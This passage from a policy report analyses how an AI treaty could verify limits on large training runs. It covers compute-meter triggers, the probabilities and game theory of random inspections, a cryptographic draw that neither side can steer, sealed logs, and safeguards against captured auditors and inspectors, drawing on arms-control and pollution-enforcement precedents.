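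If a difference above 10% triggers a visit, honest sites will set off about 237 false alarms a year, or more than four a week. If the limit is 15%, they will set off about 14 a year, or roughly one a month. So whoever sets the limit also decides how often inspectors make needless trips.

The higher limit also misses more banned runs. A banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about 17% of a week's computing at a site with 10,000 H100s, just enough to cross the 15% limit. If the operator spreads the run over two weeks, it adds about 8% to each week's reading and will usually stay under even the 10% limit. At a campus with 100,000 H100s, the run is less than 2% of one week's computing, which is too small for any usable limit to catch.

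A percentage limit therefore favours the owners of the largest campuses, and most of those are presumably in the countries with the most influence over the rules. A limit in FLOP would treat sites equally, but the meters at a large campus would have to be far more precise. The trigger works much better if the treaty bans only very large runs. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the limit in the invented case, a run would occupy all 100,000 chips for about 12 days, and an operator would struggle to explain that as a measurement error.

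The technical staff know most about meters, so they seem best placed to set the limit. The procedure proposed by Scher and colleagues could serve as a model. It lets the head of their technical body change certain limits immediately in an emergency, but a change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The United States or China could still veto a strict limit at that point.

It would do less harm at that stage, though. When a council sets a general limit, its members do not know whose data centre will cross it next year, and they need not accuse a trading partner or defend an ally. A vote on a named warehouse in China forces them to do one or the other. The council could set the limit when the treaty begins and review it every year, so that no state could raise it while its own site was under suspicion.

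Automatic triggers have a larger gap at undeclared sites, because a hidden cluster has no treaty meter. Electricity data may help with the biggest ones. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every site with an unusually high power demand, including all aluminium smelters, in case somebody has turned one into a data centre. The rule is neutral, so a visit implies no accusation. It is unclear from their draft whether these visits would count towards the yearly 20. If they did, a country with many smelters could use up the whole allowance on them. The 1,000 chips in the warehouse would not stand out in electricity data, because the chips alone would draw less than a megawatt.

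Operators could also stop sending voluntary readings, and a state that controls the electricity grid could delay or change its figures. Belfield describes a more direct test, in which an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an unreported training run may answer too late, and the auditor learns only that the chip was occupied. If a late answer or a missing reading itself counted as an anomaly, an operator could not avoid a visit by switching off the meter.

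## How many surprise visits are needed, and how can the draw be kept honest?

A random draw can send inspectors to a data centre without an accusation, a vote or a suspicious meter reading. But if one of 200 declared sites is breaking the rules, 20 random visits a year have only a 10% chance of reaching it in any given year. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how long evidence of a breach survives and how much the violator loses if inspectors find it. Keeping the draw honest is easier. Two governments that distrust each other can pick a site together using a method that neither can steer and that hides the choice from the host until the inspectors reach the gate.

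### The chance of reaching the right site

Suppose a country has declared N sites, v of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors pick n different sites at random. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to pick n sites out of N. Of those selections, C(N − v, n) contain only honest sites. The chance of reaching at least one violator is therefore:

1 − C(N − v, n) / C(N, n)

If inspectors pick 20 of 200 sites at random and one site is a violator, they have a 20/200, or 10%, chance of visiting it. If they make a fresh draw from the full list every year, the chance that they miss it five years in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so their chance of visiting it at least once is about 41%.

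With five violating sites, the chance of inspecting at least one in a single year is also about 41%. A government that had ordered all five to cheat would face that chance, while five companies cheating independently would each still face only 10%. A single violator is therefore less likely to be inspected if it keeps a forbidden run at one site than if it spreads the run over several.

Inspectors can also visit a violating site and miss the breach. If each visit to such a site detects the breach with probability d, a single violator's yearly chance of being caught is d × n/N. The table assumes that one of 200 sites is in violation and that its breach stays detectable throughout.

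| Visits a year | Caught within one year | Within five years | Within five years, if visits miss half of breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 41% | 23% |
| 50 | 25% | 76% | 49% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% | 76% |

If only one site is in violation, the chance that inspectors visit it depends only on the share of sites they visit. A quota of 15% of declared sites, like the one in the European conventional forces treaty, would keep that chance at 15% a year and 56% over five years, however many data centres a country built.

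The same formula works inside a data centre, with servers in place of sites. If an operator has tampered with the activity logs on 100 of a site's 1,000 servers, inspectors who check 30 servers at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one tampered log. The chance is almost exactly the same for 30 checks at a site where 1,000 of 10,000 servers have tampered logs. But if only 10 of 1,000 servers have them, 30 checks give a 26% chance, and inspectors would need to check about 260 servers to reach 95%.

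This favours the inspectors, because a large training run occupies many servers at once. But opening more servers helps only if the evidence is on them, not if the operator can hide the run by altering one file in the central job scheduler.

### How long the evidence lasts

The five-year figures assume that a visit can still reveal a breach years later. If a training run lasts five weeks and leaves no trace, inspectors have to visit while it is under way. At 20 visits a year, they would make about two in those five weeks, so their chance of visiting the right site in time is about 1%.

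To raise that to 41%, they would have to make 82 visits in five weeks, or roughly 850 a year. If the site instead kept logs for five years, and its operator could not alter them, 20 visits a year would give the same 41%. Such logs therefore achieve as much as a roughly fortyfold increase in visits, and they are surely cheaper than several hundred more teams of inspectors. But they cannot stop a run in progress. Evidence found four years later can support a penalty, but the company will have had its model all that time.

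### When does cheating stop paying?

Mathematicians have studied how to ration inspections since the early 1960s, when the test-ban negotiators were arguing over how many visits to allow. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) traces the field to work by Melvin Dresher in 1962 and Harold Kuhn in 1963, which the Cold War prompted. An inspection game models an inspector and an "inspectee" who may gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal outcome as an inspection scheme that induces legal behaviour, in which case inspectors have no cheating to catch.

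Say an operator gains b from a breach that nobody detects and loses c from one that inspectors detect. If the chance of detection is p, the operator can expect to gain (1 − p) × b and to lose p × c. Cheating stops paying when the second amount is at least as large as the first, which happens when:

p ≥ b / (b + c)

Suppose a company would gain $500 million from a forbidden model but lose $2 billion if inspectors found out, because it could no longer buy chips. A chance of being caught above 500/2,500, or 20%, would deter it. Twenty visits a year to 200 sites would not be enough if the evidence lasted only one year. They would be enough if logs lasted five years, though only barely if the visits missed half of all breaches.

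*Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) separates the chance that an inspector visits from the chance that she catches a violator once there. The product of the two has to reach the threshold. If inspectors could recognise a forbidden run only 15% of the time, even a yearly visit to every site would not deter the invented company in any one year. Money would then be better spent on improving meters and logs than on more visits.

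Penalties matter as much as visits. If a forbidden run leaves no trace and the chance of detection is 1%, the violator must stand to lose 99 times what it would gain, or it won't be deterred. A state that can veto any punishment loses little when inspectors catch it. As that loss approaches zero, the chance of detection needed to deter the state approaches 100%, which no affordable number of visits can achieve. Such a state may still fear exposure, because its rivals could start forbidden runs of their own.

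In *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) found that an additional sanction under American water pollution rules deterred ten times as many violations when regulators aimed it at plants that seldom broke the rules. This was because regulators seldom had to carry out the threat, not because those plants were more sensitive to penalties. An AI treaty might likewise deter more breaches with a heavy penalty for a first breach than with a series of warnings, provided that the evidence was good enough to avoid punishing honest operators.

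The inspectorate also has to keep visiting when it finds nothing. Once every operator obeys, finance ministries may see the visits as a waste and cut them, which would make cheating attractive again. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) describes a solution called leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. For data centres, the treaty could fix the share of sites that inspectors visit each year and the budget for the visits. Operators would know their chance of a visit, but not the date.

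### Operators can count

An average of one visit every ten years does not deter an operator who knows which year it will come. Operators may be able to work out when they are safe from inspection even if the timetable is secret. Crossing each site off the list after a visit, until all 200 have been seen, raises inspectors' chance of reaching a given violator within five years from 41% to 50%. But the operator of a site visited in the first month then knows that inspectors will not return for almost ten years.

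*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes Dresher's game, in which the inspector has to spread a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods and the inspectee can count the visits as they happen. The smallest version has one visit and two periods. Suppose inspectors must visit a site once a year, in either the first or the second half, and the operator wants to make one forbidden run that leaves no evidence. Assume the operator values a successful run exactly as much as it fears being caught.

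The inspectors might toss a coin to decide whether to make their one visit of the year in the first half or the second. An operator that cheats straight away then has a 50% chance of being caught, so it gains nothing on average. It does better by waiting until July. If the inspectors have already come, as they will have in half of all years, it can cheat for the rest of the year without risk. If they haven't, it knows the visit is still to come, so it behaves.

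The inspectors do better if they visit in the first half with a probability of only one-third. The patient operator can then cheat safely in a third of all years. The impatient one succeeds two-thirds of the time and is caught one-third of the time, which on balance is worth the same to it. Any other probability would let the operator do better. So even a randomly timed visit loses much of its value if the operator can tell that it has already happened.

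This counts against some of the limits in older treaties. START I and the chemical weapons treaty both allow no more than two visits of the same type to a site in a year. Under such a limit, a data centre that had its second visit in March could not be inspected in the same way again until January. An annual quota for the whole country creates the same gap if the inspectors use it up by October.

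It is safer to give every site the same small chance of a visit every day, whatever happened the day before. For an average of 20 visits a year to 200 sites, the daily chance at each site is one in 3,650. Each site's chance of at least one visit in a year falls from 10% to 9.5%, because the draw sometimes picks the same site twice. The total would be between about 12 and 28 visits in most years, so the inspectorate needs a flexible budget. A company that fears harassment could have a limit averaged over several years instead of a hard yearly cap.

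### Should experts choose instead?

Inspectors usually know something about the sites on their list. One operator may have bought far more chips than its declared jobs need, or may have refused to explain a month of high electricity use. A secretariat could use this knowledge to choose the sites itself. The best field evidence on whether that works better than a lottery comes from pollution control.

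In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India that normally chose which plants to inspect. For one group of plants, they doubled the inspection rate and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly better than a comparison group that was inspected as before. The researchers think the extra visits were poorly targeted, since the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself.

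Duflo and colleagues then used the results to build a model of how the regulator and the plants behave. The regulator concentrated its own visits heavily. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest could receive ten. In the simulations, the inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

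Research on water pollution in California suggests the same. Kang and Silveira, who studied penalties rather than visits, estimate that a uniform policy would lead to more violations because the regulator could no longer use what it knew about each polluter.

The tips in Iraq also look better when compared with random visits. If roughly one in twelve led to anything, a visit based on a tip was about 17 times as likely to succeed as a random visit would be with one violator among 200 sites. This comparison slightly overstates the tips' value, because what the inspectors found was minor.

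Still, a company with several data centres can move a forbidden run to the one that inspectors trust most, whereas a factory can't move the pollution from an old furnace. If experts always choose sites by the same signs of guilt, violators will learn which signs to avoid.

Suppose analysts put 20 of the 200 sites on a list of suspects, with a 30% chance that the list includes the one violator, and the inspectorate can make 20 visits. The last column covers the case where the operator can guess which sites are on the list and uses another site.

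| How the inspectorate uses its 20 visits | Chance of reaching the violator | If the operator avoids the list |
|---|---|---|
| All to the suspects | 30% | 0% |
| Ten to suspects, ten at random from all 200 sites | 19% | 5% |
| All at random | 10% | 10% |

Without random visits, an operator clever enough to avoid analysts' suspicion would face no risk of inspection. Random visits give every site a minimum chance of inspection, which needs to be only high enough to deter a breach. This suggests that the inspectorate should set aside visits for the random draw first, then use the rest for sites that good analysts suspect. The number of random visits needed is N × b/(b + c) divided by the chance that a visit detects a breach.

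If a violator stood to lose 19 times what it could gain, the threshold would be 5%. Ten random visits a year would keep all 200 sites at that level, assuming the visits missed nothing, and would leave ten for suspected sites. If the violator stood to lose only nine times what it could gain, the threshold would be 10% and the random visits would use up all 20. Longer-lasting logs also help, because the inspectorate can build up the same chance of detection over several years and use more of each year's visits to follow leads.

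Mixing random visits with visits to suspected sites also protects informants, because an operator cannot tell whether a tip or the random draw led to a visit. The inspectorate can also use the random visits to estimate how common violations are. Visits to suspected sites cannot show this because they leave out the sites that nobody suspected.

### A draw that neither side can steer

The chemical weapons secretariat uses its own software to draw which plants to inspect, so governments have to trust the people who run it. The United States and China would more likely want a draw that each could check and neither could influence. The host also must not learn the result in advance.

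Cryptographers solve this with a commitment, a way to fix a number now and reveal it later. They usually build one from a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can feasibly recover the text from its hash or find another text with the same hash. Someone who publishes the hash of a number therefore cannot later change the number.

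With only 100 possible numbers, the host could hash each one and see which matched. The inspectorate therefore adds a long run of random characters to its number before hashing it. The draw then works like this:

1. The host and the inspectorate agree on a list of 100 sites, numbered 0 to 99.
2. The inspectorate picks a random number r, say 57, adds the random characters and publishes the hash.
3. The host names a number h, say 68.
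4. The inspectorate works out (r + h) mod 100, the remainder after dividing the sum by 100. Since 57 + 68 = 125, the inspectors go to site 25.
5. At the gate, they show the host's officials the number 57 and the random characters. The officials hash them, compare the result with the published string and repeat the sum.

Neither side could steer the draw towards or away from site 25, because the inspectorate had fixed 57 before it heard 68, and the host named 68 without knowing 57. Until the inspectors arrive, the host knows only its own number and a meaningless string, so every site on the list is equally likely from its point of view.

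The result is random as long as at least one side picks its number at random, so each side can protect itself by doing so. If the host named 68 every time, an inspectorate that wanted to visit site 25 could choose 57. The method comes from a procedure for tossing a coin over the telephone between two people who distrust each other. *Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) describes this procedure and notes that one honest party is enough.

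The closest published precedent comes from climate policy. *An authenticated and secure accounting system for international emissions trading* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes how an international verifier could check a random sample of firms in each country without seeing the other firms' data. The country supplies a numbered list of firms. The country and the verifier each seal a number, exchange the sealed numbers and open them. They add the two numbers and divide by the length of the list, and the remainder determines which firm is chosen. They cross that firm off and repeat the draw until they have enough firms.

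In that scheme, both sides open their numbers before anybody visits, so the host country knows which firms the verifier will check. This does little harm if the meters have already stored signed readings that the firm cannot change. At a data centre without such records, the host country could warn the operator. The inspectorate can prevent this by keeping its number sealed until the team arrives, which doesn't change the arithmetic of the draw.

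Li and colleagues point out that cryptographers know how to extend a draw to several countries. The order then matters. If a third state also adds a number and names it last, a corrupt inspectorate could secretly tell that state r, and the state could then pick a number that led to the laboratory it wanted to see. To prevent this, either everyone has to seal their numbers before anyone opens one, or the host has to name its number last.

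Rivals may also distrust the hash function, since one government's experts may have designed it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) proposes a way for the United States and Russia to track each other's warheads, in which every record is run through both an American function and a Russian one and the two results are joined. To change a sealed record unnoticed, a cheat would have to break both functions. Joining the results protects secrecy less well, because a weakness in either function might reveal something about the record, but cryptographers have more elaborate combinations that protect against both tampering and leaks. The United States and China could pair the same American function with SM3, a Chinese standard.

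### What can still go wrong

A leak does the most damage before the host has named its number. If an official at the inspectorate tells the host that the sealed number r is 57, the host can choose where the team goes. For example, it can name 33 to send the team to a clean site numbered 90 (57 + 33). To guard against this, two officials could each seal a part of r, say 20 and 37, and combine the parts only after the host has answered. One part alone would be useless to the host.

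After the draw, somebody has to tell the inspectors where to go, and anyone who knows the destination can leak it. To reduce this risk, the inspectorate can shorten the time between the draw and the visit, and keep the destination from the team until it sets off. If operators at site after site seem to tidy their logs just before the inspectors arrive, the inspectorate probably has a leak.

*Dropped visits* are harder to notice. The host learns the result only if the inspectors turn up, so a dishonest inspectorate could discard a draw it disliked and start again. *Cryptographic Protocols under Quantum Attacks* (2011) mentions this as a known limit of the standard coin toss, in which a player can refuse to reveal her number after learning the other player's. Suppose a rival government controlled the inspectorate and wanted to visit any of five leading AI laboratories among the 100 sites. An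 honest draw would give it a 5% chance. If it could discard up to three draws, its chance would rise to 19%.

A daily draw with many blanks would expose this. The two sides would use 3,650 numbers, with the first 100 standing for sites and the rest meaning "no visit". Every evening the inspectorate would publish a sealed number for the next day, and the host would then reply with its own. Because this exchange happened daily, it would not warn the host of a visit. At the end of the next day, the inspectorate would open its number whether or not anyone had travelled. If the sum of the two numbers matched a site that no inspectors had visited, the inspectorate would have to explain why. The treaty could treat a refusal to open a number as a breach.

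The draw would then choose the day as well as the site, and would produce an average of ten visits a year. If the host failed to send a number, the treaty could specify that the missing number counts as zero. The host would then lose only its protection against a dishonest inspectorate.

*Disputed weights* are a political problem that no protocol can settle. A very large campus can train more dangerous models than a small site, so a violator there may have more to gain and the chance of detection should be higher. Giving large sites more than one number in the draw would raise that chance. If 20 large sites have five numbers each and 80 small ones have one, the list has 180 numbers. A large site then has a 2.8% chance of being picked in each draw that produces a visit, and a small one about 0.6%. But the owners of the large campuses will ask why they have five numbers rather than two, and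 their governments will probably take their side.

Both sides have to agree on these weights before the inspectorate seals its number, so the weights cannot reflect secret suspicions. If a site suddenly received ten numbers, its operator would know that someone had informed on it. The inspectorate could also seal the list of which sites hold which numbers and open it at the end of the year, but until then nobody could stop it from giving most of the numbers to one laboratory. It seems better to keep suspicion out of the draw and investigate it through separate visits.

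Undeclared sites have no number in the draw, so they have no chance of a visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that the IAEA's older system, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although each of these programmes was discovered or ended before it produced a weapon. Strict checks at declared sites may push a determined violator towards hidden ones.

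### Sealed lists and sealed logs

Cryptography may also ease the fear that an enemy will use a list of declared sites to choose targets. Arms control researchers have worked on this problem for nuclear sites. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) looked for ways to encourage states to commit early to a declaration of their warheads. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) then worked out a version for North Korea's nuclear sites.

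In the second scheme, North Korea would write its whole declaration at once and hand over a single short string that commits it to the contents. The researchers lay a grid over the map, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, or about 151,200 for the whole country. For each point, North Korea seals an entry with a description of the site there or a statement that there is none. It hashes the sealed entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one string is left. Later it can open the entry for any single point and prove that it was in the original declaration, without revealing anything about the others.

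The scheme also helps with undeclared sites. If the United States suspects a building, it names the coordinates, and North Korea has to show what it sealed for that point, so it cannot quietly add the building to its list after hearing them. If the declaration includes the site, inspectors can wait and check it later. If it does not, the accusation becomes much more specific, and Philippe and colleagues propose a special inspection.

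A sealed list, however, prevents the secret draw from surprising the host. If the inspectorate draws site 25 but does not know where it is, it has to ask the host to open that entry, and the host then learns the destination first. Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would be more confident if it could pick sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to reveal them in an order of its own choosing. For large data centres, surprise probably matters more than keeping the list secret, because satellites can see the buildings. A sealed list may suit military sites better, with inspectors already waiting in the country when the host opens the entry.

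Sealing can also protect the logs that much of the arithmetic depends on. In Perry's system, each side would send the other a sealed record whenever it moved, repaired or dismantled a warhead. At agreed intervals, the recipient could choose some of these records and ask for particular details, such as the place and the type of work. Each record would contain the hash of the previous one for the same warhead, so nobody could rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain. The team behind the plan showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

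A data centre could do the same with its job records, sending the inspectorate a sealed entry every hour. After the draw, inspectors would pick entries at random and ask the operator to open them. If the operator had deleted or altered the originals, it could not open the entries, and the treaty could count that as a breach.

The seal guarantees only that nobody has changed the record since it was sealed, not that the record is true. Perry argues that the United States and Russia have their own reasons to keep accurate warhead databases, since an error could mean a lost or stolen weapon. But an AI company that wanted to hide a training run could write a false entry from the start, so inspectors would still have to compare the opened entries with electricity readings and re-run some of the jobs.

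## Who gains from steering a visit, and which safeguards work?

A sealed draw protects only the visits it selects. People still have to order the other visits, pay the inspectors, book their flights and read their reports, and many of these people could gain from doing their jobs badly. The best-tested safeguard comes from an experiment in India, where false reports of compliance fell by about 80% after factories lost the power to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Most other safeguards are supported only by a few cases or by common sense, and all of them have drawbacks.

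| Who gains | What they can corrupt | Main safeguard | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government that hosts leading laboratories | Trigger, site, access | No vote on visits to itself | It may refuse to sign |
| Rival government | Trigger, site | Quotas and limits on what it learns | Fewer honest requests |
| Agency that also promotes AI | Site, time | Separate inspectorate | Less to offer in return for access |
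| Company that hires its own auditors | Inspectors, findings | Random assignment, pooled pay, re-checks | Higher fees |
| Inspector who wants a job in industry | Findings | Cooling-off period | Fewer experts |
| Anyone who can warn the site | Time | Telling few people, and late | Teams based near the sites |

### Governments that vote on visits to themselves

The chemical weapons treaty and the test ban both bar the accuser and the accused from voting on an inspection. Whether this favours one side depends on the voting rule.

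In a council of 15 like the one in the book treaty, barring the accused country from voting helps inspectors only when the vote is on whether to block a visit. When a visit needs approval, barring the accuser can hurt them. If the United States needs eight votes to approve a visit to China and neither country may vote, it has to find all eight among the other 13 members. The treaty should therefore lower the approval threshold by one when it bars the accuser.

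A host government can also use money to steer visits. On the United Nations scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22% of the regular budget and China about 20%. If an AI inspectorate shared its costs in the same way, either country could punish an unwelcome visit by paying late. The head of the inspectorate would know this when choosing the next site, so either country could influence the choice without a vote.

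*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes funding private AI evaluators through compulsory fees that companies pay in advance, with a reserve for repeat tests that the payers cannot veto. An international inspectorate could charge a fee on each declared chip, but the fee would have to be small because it would give owners one more reason not to declare chips.

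The host also controls inspectors' access. The two older treaties have a simple remedy: inspectors must record what they could not see. Under the test ban treaty, the report must describe how much access the team had, and inspectors who disagree with it may attach their own observations, according to the text from the Centre for International Law. Under the chemical treaty, every member receives the team's assessment of the host's cooperation.

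Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators should be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a finding in its own right. In the invented case, the company that closed Hall 3 could not then have got a clean report. The inspectors would have written that they counted the chips in two halls and did not know what the third was used for.

### Rivals that ask too often

A rival may request visits to learn secrets or to slow a competitor down. If each visit stops a campus of 100,000 H100 chips for a day, and an hour on one chip is worth $2 (an assumption), a visit costs the owner about $5 million. Twenty visits a year would cost nearly $100 million and use up more than 5% of the campus's computing time.

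Quotas limit this damage, but it would be better to remove a rival's reason for causing it. Inspectors can copy sealed logs without stopping any jobs. If the treaty forbids them to interrupt permitted work, a rival gains little time by sending them.

Secrets are harder to protect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes software that would read a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contained forbidden research. He notes that outsiders would have to be sure that the review happens every time and that nobody has tricked the AI system doing it. The accuser would also have to trust a yes-or-no answer.

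The test ban treaty has a simpler protection that would work alongside this one. The inspected state sees a draft of the report and has 48 hours to identify information unrelated to the suspected breach. The Director-General then decides what to remove. An AI treaty could copy this procedure. It could also drop the observer that both older treaties allow the accusing state to send, since an observer who knows AI could learn a good deal just by walking through the halls.

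Limits on inspection requests can help a suspected state avoid scrutiny. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, no member has to accept two inspections at once, and a single inspection can last 60 days, or up to 130 with an extension. The high bar for approval makes this clause difficult to exploit. But if an AI treaty made requests easier, an ally of the suspected state could ask for a long inspection of a harmless campus and block other inspections while a five-week training run finished elsewhere. A cap on visits to each site, or a short time limit for each visit, would avoid this.

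Penalties for abusive requests are the weakest of these tools, because an accuser can be honestly mistaken, as governments seem to have been with most of their tips on Iraq. A gentler version would give each state a few requests a year and restore any that uncovered a breach. This would limit harassment of rivals while letting states with good intelligence keep making requests.

### Agencies that promote what they police

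From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics accused it of neglecting safety, and in 1974 Congress passed a law to abolish the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a different agency took over research and development.

The split did not solve the problem. In 2001 the NRC's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that engineers could look for cracks at the top of the reactor. The owner wanted to wait until a refuelling planned for the spring, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers discovered that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, down to a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made its decision in large part to save the owner money.

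A few weeks' delay was enough to compromise the inspection at Davis-Besse, even though no one had tampered with the choice of site. The NRC also had inspectors stationed at the plant. Scher notes that it has had them at every American nuclear plant since 1978, and offers them as a precedent for full-time auditors inside AI companies. Davis-Besse suggests that such auditors will not help much if their superiors worry about the company's income.

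The IAEA still both inspects nuclear plants and supports civilian nuclear technology, as Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. A separate Department of Safeguards does the inspections, but one Director General is responsible for both jobs.

An AI inspectorate could leave aid to a sister organisation with its own head and budget, which would help countries on condition that they admitted the inspectors. There is a decent argument for having one body do both. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspectors partly because they get help with reactors, medicine and farming, and an AI inspectorate that offered nothing would have to rely on pressure. But conditional aid from a sister organisation would still give countries a reason to accept inspections, and the person choosing the sites would not have to worry about the aid programme's popularity.

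American lawmakers may be about to repeat the old mistake of giving oversight of an industry to a body that also promotes it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft federal bill from June 2026 would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license most of the bodies that assess frontier models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. The department's interest in selling American models abroad could conflict with its role in deciding who assesses them.

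Sport has had the same conflict of interest. International federations sell their sports to broadcasters and sponsors, and they used to also decide which athletes to test for drugs. Lamine Diack, who led world athletics until 2015, took money to protect Russian athletes who had failed tests, and a French court convicted him of corruption in 2020. Since 2017 a separate Athletics Integrity Unit has chosen whom to test. Many other federations have handed the job to the International Testing Agency, which began work in 2018.

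But taking one decision away from the host may only shift the corruption to the next. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the International Olympic Committee ran the testing, so Russia did not control who gave samples. The laboratory was Russian, however, and its staff swapped dirty samples for clean ones at night with the help of the security service. An AI inspectorate would be open to the same kind of tampering if it drew its sites by lot but let the host's institute analyse the logs.

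### Auditors whom the operator pays

AI companies usually choose their own evaluators and often pay them. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have also limited what evaluators can see and given them very little time. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, then picked the consultancy Accenture as a partner. Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2028, so a market for such auditors is forming quickly.

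Anyone who depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a bundle of risky mortgages from one credit rating agency to the next until one gave it the top grade. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

The experiment that tested a remedy took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But auditors and people at the plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees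 (about $200), much less than the cost of taking the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They ran the experiment over two years, alongside their study of extra inspections. Half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

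- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats earned up to 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

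Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The misreporting was especially blatant for soot and dust, where auditors found 7% of plants over the limit and repeat measurements found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the improvement, which was mainly in water pollution. The share of readings that met the standard hardly rose, so many heavily polluting plants reduced their pollution but still exceeded the legal limit.

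Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants that did not pay them. An AI inspectorate therefore needs to change whom its inspectors depend on for their income, rather than find unusually virtuous people. Rotating auditors is unlikely to be enough, since the old system already had a three-year limit.

The experiment does not show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor chosen by the plant will want to be rehired however well she is paid, and one assigned at random may still take a bribe if nobody checks her readings. Accuracy rose sharply when the bonus began in the second year, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus's introduction.

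A polluting plant usually goes on polluting, so a second team can measure its chimney ten days after the first and expect roughly the same result. At a data centre, the training run may be over by then, and a second team could only re-read the same sealed logs and re-run the same jobs. Bribes could also be far larger. A textile factory might offer an auditor a few thousand rupees, but a company that stood to gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a forbidden model could offer an inspector more than she would earn in a lifetime.

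Both sets of plants also knew when the auditor was coming, and only the repeat measurements were a surprise. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether audits should be unannounced, but they suggest that surprise checks on the auditors are worthwhile.

Kalkar and colleagues would build much of the Gujarat system into law. Companies would pay into a compulsory fund, and an administrator outside their control would assign the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess, and their pay would not depend on how many failures they found.

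The proposal also includes a method used by forensic laboratories, which slip test cases into an examiner's ordinary work. An AI inspectorate could arrange for a willing operator to hide a mock forbidden job in its logs, then see whether the next inspection team noticed it.

If a re-check costs as much as an audit, the Gujarat system costs about 54,000 rupees per plant. That is a little more than twice the old price but not outrageous, and part of the increase is the cost of taking measurements instead of inventing them.

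### Inspectors with careers to think about

An inspector whom no AI company pays may still hope to work for one later. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, and senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An inspector who wants to make that move has a reason to accept a weak explanation for a strange log entry.

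The usual safeguard is a cooling-off period, during which a former inspector may not work for the companies she inspected. If she earns $130,000, could earn $500,000 at one of them, and has to spend two years in a job at her old salary, the rule costs her $740,000, or nearly six years' pay. Losing that much would deter many good engineers from applying to be inspectors.

Paying inspectors more would be affordable. Fifty inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, roughly what the UN inspectorate in Iraq spent in cash. That is less than 1% of the cost of the chips on a campus of 100,000 H100s at 2025 prices. Politics is more likely to be the obstacle, since few governments would want to pay a foreign inspector several times as much as their own ministers.

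Fixed terms are another way to stop inspectors from growing too close to the companies they visit. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a brain drain. Even if nobody left early, it would have to replace about 14 of its roughly 100 inspectors every year. At any time, about one inspector in seven is in her last year and looking for a job, which is when she is easiest to tempt, so a fixed term without a cooling-off period may make the problem worse.

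Still, the limit might do less harm in AI than in chemistry, because an AI inspectorate needs newcomers anyway. Nerve agents have not changed much since the 1990s, but an engineer who left the industry seven years ago would know little about how companies train models today.

A more immediate problem is that many AI experts own shares in the companies they would assess. *Frontier AI Auditing* would ban lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they audit, but let other team members hold it if they disclose it. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone who holds such shares, or whose close relatives do. The first rule is weaker, but it keeps more experts available.

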